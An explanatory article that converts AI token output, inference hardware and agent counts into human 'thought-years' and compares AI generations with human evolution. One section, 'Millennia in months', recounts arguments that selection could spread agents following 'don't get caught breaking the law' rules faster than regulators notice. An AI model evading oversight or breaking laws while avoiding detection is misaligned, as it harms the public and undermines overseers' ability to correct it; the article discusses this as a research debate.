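# How much time AI populations live through compared with human evolution and history

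## What does it mean to compare AI time with human time?

Comparing AI time with human time means asking how much thinking and inherited change a population of AI systems goes through in a given period, compared with people. A person thinks at much the same speed throughout life, and human generations are 25 to 30 years apart. An AI system can produce text faster than a person can think it, a company can run many copies of the system at once, and developers often release a successor within months. The choice of unit can change the size of the difference by a factor of millions.

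Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model for a year. Each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person and works sixteen hours a day, about as long as a person is awake. In one calendar year, each copy does as much thinking as a person would in ten years. Together the copies do ten million years of human thinking, roughly two thousand times the length of recorded history. Yet the population may have gone through no generations, if the company kept the same model, or one, if it replaced the model with a retrained successor.

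Amodei, who heads the leading AI developer Anthropic, expects numbers of this size. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" partly as a model that could run as millions of instances on the computers used to train it, with each instance taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei bases the figure of millions on the computing clusters he projects for about 2027. He adds that an instance may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

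### What the million copies are

The copies in this example are language models, programs that process text as tokens. A token is a short piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average. A common word is usually one token and a rare one two or three. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Because this produces tokens one at a time, we can measure a copy's speed in tokens per second.

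The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. In training, computers run the model on huge amounts of text or on scored tasks, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce tokens in response to a question or a job. It normally doesn't change the weights, so a model that has answered a billion questions has the same weights as before the first one, unless its developer trains it further on those answers.

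A copy is one running instance of the model. A million copies share the same weights and differ only in the text each is processing, so they are far more alike than any million people. Sharing weights also lets them learn in a way people cannot. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, describes how a developer could average what many copies learn into one weight update and apply it to all of them. He estimated that a million copies learning at human speed would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day.

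An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next. The systems Amodei has in mind do tasks that take hours, days or weeks on their own, much as a capable employee would. When an agent's run ends, only what it or its operator saved remains. Those notes and instructions can go to the next agent, so information can pass down a line of agents while the model's weights stay fixed. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that assessments of whether an AI deployment can evolve should examine both the model and the whole system around it.

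### Four clocks

Four measures of elapsed time are at work in the example.

| Clock | How to get it | Reading in the example | Nearest human quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Ordinary dates | 1 year | The same calendar |
| Serial time per copy | Calendar time × speed multiple | 10 years | A stretch of one life |
| Total thought-years | Serial time × parallel copies | 10 million years | The labour of a workforce |
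| Generations | Count steps of inheritance with variation | 0 or 1 | A line of descent |

The speed multiple is a copy's speed divided by a person's. Multiplication gives the serial and total figures, but counting generations requires examining what the population inherited and from what.

Historians of human beings rarely need to distinguish between serial time, total time and the number of generations. People think at roughly the same speed, and a thousand years contains 33 to 40 generations, so the dates more or less determine all three. For AI systems, each quantity can change independently. A faster chip changes serial time and a bigger data centre changes total time, but neither adds a generation.

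Serial time is the closest to a lifetime because each thought can build on the one before it, though whether a copy experiences that time is a separate question. Total time is closer to person-years of labour. A million people who each work for ten years do ten million years of labour, but each gains only ten years of experience, and many jobs can't be divided among a million people. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human thinking speed, so that "a year passes every week" inside the group. That year is serial time, and the total for the same week is close to 300,000 years. Research in the story still moves only about 50 times faster than it otherwise would, because the copies have too little computing power for their experiments. This research speedup is an assumption of the story, not a measurement, but it shows how little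 of a large total may become progress.

The number of AI generations depends on how a generation is defined. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define it as one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. By that definition, the example includes at most four generations, however fast the copies think.

### The thought-year

Adding up the thinking of machines in human years requires a rate of exchange. The one used here starts from 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, and from a day with sixteen waking hours:

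380 words × 60 minutes × 16 hours × 365 days ≈ 133 million words

133 million words ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 178 million tokens

So a thought-year is about 178 million tokens. By the same figures, a person thinks at about 8.4 tokens per second, and a copy that thinks ten times as fast produces 84.

The figure of 380 words a minute comes from Steinhardt, who took it from a 1990 study by Korba. It measures what Korba called elliptic thought, the clipped phrases in which people mostly think. Written out as full sentences, the same thoughts ran to about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it is close to the speeds at which people read (about 300) and listen (about 400). At 4,200 words a minute, a thought-year would be nearly two billion tokens, and the ten million years in the example would shrink to about 900,000.

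The number of hours a person is assumed to think each day also matters, though less. Steinhardt assumes that a human thinks around the clock, which gives about 263 million tokens a year. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) uses the same 380 words a minute but an eight-hour working day, which gives about 240,000 tokens a day, half the sixteen-hour figure. Steinhardt estimated that the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could have produced 900 billion tokens, or about 3,400 years of human thought. At the sixteen-hour rate of 178 million tokens a year, the same tokens come to about 5,100 years. If the million copies ran day and night for a year, each would complete fifteen thought-years, for a total of fifteen million.

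A harder problem is that models and people may not get the same amount of work done per token. Steinhardt observes that models write as well as think, sometimes producing text that people write slowly, such as code, and that they are also wordy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, whereas a person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 in that time. On these tasks, a thought-year of GPT-5's output therefore did between a thirtieth and a third of a human year's work. For translation, however, GPT-5 needed far fewer tokens than a human translator would think through while doing the same job.

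The thought-year is therefore a convention for converting a number of tokens into a length of time that readers can picture and compare. It does not measure how good the thinking was.

### What selection requires

Evolution by natural selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. Members of the population must vary, later members must resemble the ones they came from (heredity), and some variants must leave more successors than others. Elapsed thought is not one of the conditions, so ten million thought-years do not by themselves mean that a population has evolved. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will easily meet all three conditions, because users want models for different purposes, developers build new models from old ones, and the designs that do well get more copies and more imitators.

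The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, makes the conditions exact. Let *z* be the value of some trait in a member of the population, and *w* the number of successors that member leaves. Over one generation the average of the trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of successors. The covariance is the part due to selection, and it is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term covers differences between a parent and its successors, through mutation, say, or through learning that the successors inherit. Hendrycks points out that the equation contains no reference to genes or biology. It contains none to hours or thoughts either. In the example every copy has the same weights, so any trait that depends on the weights alone has the same value throughout the population. The covariance is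 zero. Inference leaves the weights as they were, so the other term is zero as well, and both stay at zero whether the copies think for a minute or for ten million years.

Thinking can still contribute to evolution if its results pass to successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to their paper on coexistence, compares three ways a population might adjust to a changed environment. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and the population shifts only as better-suited individuals multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if those individuals start out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is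 the fastest in their model and Darwinian evolution the slowest. Lo and Zhao measure speed in generations, so converting their results to calendar time requires knowing how long a generation lasts.

Lo and Zhao begin with OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours of calendar time. That adds up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 150 years of sixteen-hour days, without adjusting for how fast the agents work. Lo and Zhao liken the search to evolution because the agents tried variants, kept the promising ones and shared what they found. But the search evolved ideas about an equation. If all the agents ran on the same weights from start to finish, the model itself went through no generations.

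### Millennia in months

Hendrycks thinks the kind of drastic change that takes evolution thousands of years in a natural species could take a year among AIs. What matters, he writes, is the number of generations, and several AI generations might fit into a few minutes. He gives no measured generation length and no estimate of how strongly selection would act in each generation, though his conclusion depends on both.

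People compare AI time with human time because an AI population could develop goals that nobody designed, and could do so before anyone noticed. Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents the rule "don't break the law", and less scrupulous companies that change it to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents under the looser rule have more options and tend to win business, so their numbers grow even if no one wants a population of lawbreaking agents. If this shift took decades, regulators and developers would have time to see it and correct it.

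Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. An announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), quotes Steels, an AI researcher, calling the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), replies that selection by itself does not make AIs selfish, since dogs and cattle also evolved under selection and their breeders chose docility. He argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and he thinks a truly Darwinian regime is further off than *Evolvable AI* suggests.

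Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), answer that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They call for "restrained confidence" in any predicted date, but want regulation before the danger is obvious. Breeding is a form of selection, so the number of generations matters on either view.

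A thousand years is 33 to 40 human generations. To pass through as many in half a year, a line of AI systems would need a new generation about every five days, whereas Lo and Zhao put today's cycle at three months to a year. Each of these five-day generations would also need variation, either new or left over from earlier ones, for selection to act on.

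## How fast does one AI system think, compared with a person?

One copy of a leading AI model produced about 100 tokens per second in late 2026, roughly 12 times the human rate of 8.4 tokens per second used in the thought-year. The fastest services exceed 1,000 tokens per second, or about 120 times the human rate. The AI's speed is easy to measure, but the human rate is much less certain, and choosing a different one can lower the multiple of 12 to about 1 or raise it to nearly 40.

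### How fast people think

Researchers have measured reading and speaking far better than thinking. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies of silent reading and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. Reading aloud averaged 183. For thinking, Steinhardt and Epoch AI both use Korba's figure of 380 words per minute, while *AI 2027* uses 10 words per second, or 600 per minute.

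Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured human speed in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist writes about 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for other skilled activities, such as memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. The 10-bit figure covers what a person decides and does, but not the processing that turns light on the retina into a recognised face.

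The table converts each rate to tokens and compares it with a copy that produces 100 tokens per second.

| Human rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Speed multiple of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits per second, as typed English | 120 | 2.7 | 38 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 25 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 19 |
| Thought in clipped phrases (Korba) | 380 | 8.4 | 12 |
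| Thought in *AI 2027* | 600 | 13.3 | 7.5 |
| The same clipped thought, written out in full | 4,200 | 93 | 1.1 |

The top and bottom rows are the weakest comparisons. The top row compares a model's thinking with a person's typing, and the bottom row counts full sentences that people never form. The rows between them give multiples from 7.5 to 25. A human rate of 380 words per minute gives a multiple within that range, though it rests on one study from 1990. The choice of human rate also changes other people's estimates. *AI 2027* describes copies that think 50 times as fast as a person, which would be 79 times as fast at Korba's rate.

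### Estimates from before language models

Earlier writers expected much larger multiples. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His examples were brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of a particular person's brain. He wrote that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a society of emulations and guessed that a typical emulation would run about 1,000 times as fast as a person.

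The speed multiple has a clear meaning for an emulation, because the emulation goes through the same steps as the slower mind it copies. A language model has no such original, so its speed has to be compared with a person's using something both produce, such as words or finished work.

Bostrom also pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why this ten-millionfold gap is a misleading measure of how much faster an AI could think, though many people have since used it as one. On the A100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2020, even the smallest multiplication of two matrices (grids of numbers) takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock cycles. A large model does hundreds of these multiplications, one after another,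 for each token.

### Why tokens come one at a time

To produce a token, the software turns the text so far into lists of numbers, which pass through the model's layers in order. A large model may have about a hundred layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, and the next layer can't start until it has the result. The software picks the next token from the last layer's output and adds it to the input for the next pass, so the passes also have to run one after another.

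A model can read a long report far faster than it could write one, because the report's tokens already exist and the model can process thousands of them in one pass. The speeds in this section are all writing speeds, where writing includes the reasoning that a model writes out for itself before it answers.

The blog post estimates that the inner chain of a model with 100 layers contains at least 200 matrix multiplications in a row, each taking about 100 microseconds when the chip is used well. That gives 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second, which the post presents as the reason nobody served models much faster. Services have since easily exceeded 50 tokens per second. This is possible because, by the post's own figures, a multiplication can take as little as 4.5 microseconds. At that minimum, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per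 second but leave most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

Arithmetic is usually not what holds a fast service back, though. Before a chip can multiply by the weights, it has to read them from memory, and it does so again for every token. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* works through the case of Nvidia's H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second:

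80 GB ÷ 3.3 TB per second ≈ 24 milliseconds, or 42 tokens per second

A model whose weights fill the whole memory could go no faster than 42 on one chip. The operator can exceed this limit by splitting the weights across several chips, so that each chip reads only its own share.

But the chips then have to combine their partial results, normally twice in every layer. Epoch AI gives 30 microseconds as the minimum for one such exchange on a standard eight-chip H100 machine, even when the chips have almost nothing to send. In a model of 100 layers, the 200 exchanges take at least 6 milliseconds per token. If eight chips share the 80 gigabytes, reading takes 3 milliseconds and the exchanges take 6, so each token takes 9 milliseconds and the speed is about 111 tokens per second. With 64 chips, reading takes less than half a millisecond, but the exchanges still take at least 6 milliseconds, so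 the speed stays below 160 tokens per second.

Because of this delay, called latency, adding more hardware increases speed by less and less. In Epoch AI's model, an AI system's speed falls with the square root of its size and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A system four times as large runs about half as fast, and chips that read memory eight times as fast only double the speed.

### Why faster copies mean fewer copies

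Once a chip has read a weight, it can use that weight for many copies at once. Operators therefore group requests into batches, so reading the weights once produces one token for every copy in the batch. Larger batches lower the cost per token, but past some size they slow each copy down, because every copy adds arithmetic and has its own earlier text for the chip to read.

If the same eight chips work separately, each holding the whole model and running a batch of ten copies, they run 80 copies at 42 tokens per second each, or 3,360 in total. Joined together, they run one batch of ten copies at 111 tokens per second each, or 1,110 in total. Each copy is 2.6 times as fast, but total output is two thirds lower. In practice, an operator would lose less than this by fitting more copies into the joined batch, but total output would still fall.

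Under Steinhardt's formula for this trade-off, an operator can replace *k*³ copies with one copy that runs *k*² times as fast, and total output falls only by a factor of *k*. For example, 125 copies become one that is 25 times as fast, with a fifth of the total output. Epoch AI agrees that this would work indefinitely if messages between chips took no time, but finds that latency stops it in practice.

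Customers pay more for faster output. Simon Willison, a software developer who logs model speeds on his blog, noted that in February 2026 Anthropic offered a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. By November the premium was smaller, at double the price for up to 2.5 times the speed (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Prices reflect competition as well as costs, so they are only a rough guide to how many normal-speed copies one fast copy displaces.

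Some techniques raise speed without reducing the number of copies as much. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model drafts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have produced. Checking five tokens takes hardly longer than producing one, because the chips read the weights only once. Epoch AI estimates that this can make a model up to twice as fast at the same cost.

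Another way to speed up a model is to change the chip it runs on. The American company Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, each with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post for Cerebras, the weights stay on these chips while tokens flow through layers that span several of them, so the system avoids the delay of fetching weights from outside memory. The Canadian startup Taalas has gone further and built one particular model into the circuitry. Models can also be designed so that they don't generate tokens one at a time. Diffusion language models, for example, start from a passage of blanks and fill in many of them at each step, so they need fewer passes than there are tokens.

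### Speeds in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* independently measures the model that the testing company ranked first for intelligence in November 2026. At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 103 tokens per second and took 232 seconds to begin its answer. Most of that delay would normally be spent on reasoning. At 103 tokens per second, the model could produce about 24,000 tokens in 232 seconds. A person thinking at 380 words per minute would need 47 minutes to get through the same amount of text.

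| Model and service | Date | Tokens per second | Speed multiple | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 103 | 12 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | November 2026 | up to about 260 | 30 | 2.5 times the row above |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | August 2026 | up to 750 | 89 | Cerebras |
| Mercury 2 | mid-2026 | 939 | 111 | Artificial Analysis |
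| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | over 1,200 | 142 | OpenAI |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | February 2026 | 17,000 | 2,000 | Taalas |

The faster rows mostly belong to weaker models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) describes a smaller version of its coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, that runs on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Nine days after the release, OpenAI had it running at more than 1,200. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual informal test, the full model was much slower but drew a much better pelican. Mercury 2, a diffusion model, was the fastest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, but other models led on intelligence. The model on the Taalas chip dates from July 2024 and has only eight billion weights, stored at low precision.

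GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception, since it was OpenAI's best model when Cerebras began serving it at 750 tokens per second. Er says this is 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5 ordinarily runs at about 68 tokens per second. At first, only selected customers could use the fast version.

AI thinking speed has risen quickly relative to human speed. In April 2023 Steinhardt measured GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at 370 words per minute, almost exactly the human rate. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, and Fable 5.2 is already more than twice that fast. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed corresponds to 84 to 840 tokens per second, and strong models already run near both ends of that range.

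### How long the work takes

Tokens per second measure how fast a system writes. To measure how fast it gets work done, we can compare how long it and a person take to finish the same job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

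p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

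The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, based on how many hours the task takes a person. The formula doesn't include the agent's own running time, so an agent that finishes in ten minutes and one that takes a week get the same horizon if they succeed equally often. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't imply that an AI can now think for 27 hours, or that it has become 27 times as fast.

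Even as a measure of task difficulty, human time is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks from 2 to 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that many of the human times for the longest tasks are guesses rather than measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In early 2026 the best models were also solving so many of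 METR's tasks that few were left to distinguish between them. Cotra says this is why the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

To calculate an agent's working speed, we also need to know how long it takes to finish a task. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which allows a rough estimate. At 100 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take 17 minutes and a million take 2 hours 47 minutes. An agent with a speed multiple of 12 would thus take between 0.28 and 2.8 times as long as the person, not counting any time spent waiting for tools or people. At 750 tokens per second, the same work would take between 2 and 22 minutes.

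Those token counts come from a 2025 model, and newer models can need far fewer. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks, and a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5, for similar scores. If two models write equally fast and one needs a third of the tokens, it finishes in a third of the time, though both have the same speed multiple. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on a computer-use test, the model took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. OpenAI gives no human time for those tasks, so the 40 minutes can't be converted into a multiple of human speed.

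A faster token rate doesn't speed up finished work by as much either. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Sol finished in 11 hours 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours 27 minutes. Sol wrote about 11 times as fast as Fable 5 but finished only seven times as fast. On GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times as fast as the same model in its ordinary service.

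### Tokens and thoughts

A model may need many tokens for what a person does in one thought because each token gets roughly the same amount of computing. When a problem needs more computing than one pass through the model's layers provides, the model has to write out intermediate steps and read them back. People do much of this work without words. A programmer may glance at a page of code and see that something is wrong without forming a sentence, while a model may write several hundred tokens checking the code before it reaches the same conclusion.

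The speed multiple instead understates the difference between a model and a person when the model can rely on what it learned in training, as in translation or recalling an obscure function that a person would have to look up. In these cases, one pass replaces minutes of human effort.

Comparing amounts of arithmetic instead of words gives a very different result. The blog post on clock speeds assumes that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a large language model needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² per token. A model with the brain's computing power could therefore write 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, so a copy that writes 100 tokens per second does between a hundredth and a tenth as much computing as a person. The post's conclusion that language models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense goes too far, because the estimate for the brain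 is very uncertain and the amount of arithmetic is a poor guide to how soon a problem gets solved. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than a person even though it does far less computing than a brain.

There are also tasks where speed helps little. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A faster copy of a model could have produced more designs in the same time, but someone would still have had to judge whether any were good, and models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

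## How many years of thought do all the copies add up to in a calendar year?

In early 2026 the world's AI systems were writing roughly 35 to 100 million thought-years of text per calendar year. The newest chips alone could have produced more, perhaps as much as 3.6 billion thought-years. People still think more in total, about 8.3 billion thought-years a year, because there are 8.3 billion people alive and a thought-year is defined as about what one person thinks in a year.

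All such totals divide something computers do by something a person does. The choice of divisor can change the result several hundredfold.

### Three ways to count a workforce

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. To do this, it first estimated how many tokens OpenAI produced. It worked out from news reports about the company's hardware that the chips available for inference matched about 480,000 H100s and could do roughly 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

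Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens per day from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter as much for software that calls the model directly gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate from the two approaches combined was 19 trillion tokens a day.

| Method | OpenAI's daily total | One person's daily amount | Workers |
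|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens thought in eight hours | 80 million |
| Tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do eight hours of human work | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at 10¹⁵ per second for 24 hours | about 100,000 |

The thinking method treats each GPT-5 token as worth one token of human thought. The task method uses the number of tokens GPT-5 spent on software tasks that METR had timed people doing. Because the value of a token varies so much between tasks, Epoch AI combined the two methods into a headline figure of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

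The brain method ignores tokens and asks how many brains' worth of arithmetic the chips could do. Epoch AI included it to show how earlier estimates worked, and described the result as around 500 times smaller than its own. Its figures don't support that:

7 million ÷ 100,000 = 70

Without rounding, the brain method gives 116,000 workers, which makes the headline estimate about 60 times larger. For it to be 500 times larger, the headline estimate would have to be at least 50 million. The abstract of Epoch AI's article gives the number as "tens of millions", so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. The comparison also mixes working hours, because the brain method assumes a brain that runs all day while the other two methods assume an eight-hour shift. If the brain also ran for eight hours a day, the same chips would amount to about 350,000 workers, and the headline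 estimate would be only 20 times larger.

For adding up thought, the thinking method is the one to use, since a thought-year is also a number of tokens:

19 trillion × 365 ÷ 178 million ≈ 39 million thought-years per calendar year

The task method measures what those thought-years accomplished. On work that GPT-5 could do, they replaced between 2.4 and 24 million full-time people.

Epoch AI thought 19 trillion tokens a day plausible partly because Google's models handled about 35 trillion, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Google's total very likely includes the text its models read as well as the text they wrote. If they read eight tokens for every one they wrote, they wrote only about 4 trillion a day.

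### What the chips could produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the worldwide capacity of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. About 3.4 million of them existed in late 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI supposes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights that was the most capable open model when the article came out in May.

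The chips sit in racks of 72. For each token, a rack reads 500 gigabytes of weights from memory once for the whole batch of users, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens of input and gets 1,000 tokens back. Each user then adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The two kinds of work can overlap, so the time to serve a batch of *B* users is whichever takes longer:

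t = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds

Adding users raises the rack's output until there are about 870 of them. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and output stops rising. With 870 users, the formula gives about 670,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which it adjusted to match 111 test runs on real hardware, gives 400,000. At that rate, the 27,000 racks of GB200s produce about 11 billion tokens per second, and the 21,000 racks of GB300s bring the total to 20 billion.

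Longer inputs lower this figure sharply. The model compares each token with all the text before it, so the arithmetic grows faster than the length of the text. The chips must also keep more of each user's earlier text in memory and read it again for every new token. Each token per second, sustained for a year, adds up to 31.5 million tokens, or 0.178 thought-years.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | World output, tokens per second | Thought-years per calendar year |
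|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million | 90 million |

Agents increasingly work with long inputs. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, replayed real coding sessions in which the median input was 88,000 tokens and the longest 1% exceeded 675,000. That would place much agent work between the two lower rows of the table. However, Epoch AI treats every request as new. SemiAnalysis found that agents make many calls in a row and mostly resend text the system has already processed. If the operator stores the results of that processing, the chips can skip most of the arithmetic on the input, so the figure of 90 million is probably too low for a well-run service.

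Epoch AI finds that capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. If that held during 2026, the range at the end of the year would be about 300 million to 12 billion thought-years, and the upper figure would exceed all human thought in a year. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents rose much faster than raw computing, which grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, total computing would eventually grow at the same slower rate.

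### How many agents is that?

Epoch AI has also estimated how many agents future hardware could run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an October report by Li, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* Li started with projected shipments, for 2025 to 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. He worked out how many GB300-equivalent chips the industry could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each could run at once. An agent here means one session that runs without stopping.

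Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number of agents using leading models at 33 to 171 million. If they never stopped, they would add up to that many years of thought in a calendar year. A week has 168 hours, so each agent would work as long as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, and together they would match the weekly hours of about 140 to 720 million employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

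The choice of model matters more than any other assumption. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives Li's results for individual models. The lowest is 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, and the highest is 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Those 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, though at a lower level of ability.

These counts of hours leave out how fast each agent thinks, and the number of agents is hard to interpret without that speed. Artificial Analysis tests systems that serve DeepSeek V4 Pro by measuring how many agents they can keep running at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second each, which is about 2.4, 7 or 21 times the speed of human thought.

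Claude Fable 5 ordinarily wrote about 68 tokens per second. An agent writing at that speed all year would complete about 12 thought-years, so 30 to 60 million such agents would complete about 360 to 720 million thought-years. Real agents would complete fewer because they spend part of their time waiting for tools and reading new input.

### What the copies produce in practice

Companies usually publish a single total for the tokens their models process, without separating input from output, and the difference between the two is large. An agent that makes fifty calls to a model may send it the same documents fifty times, and they count as new tokens each time. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the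 agents' tokens were text they had already read.

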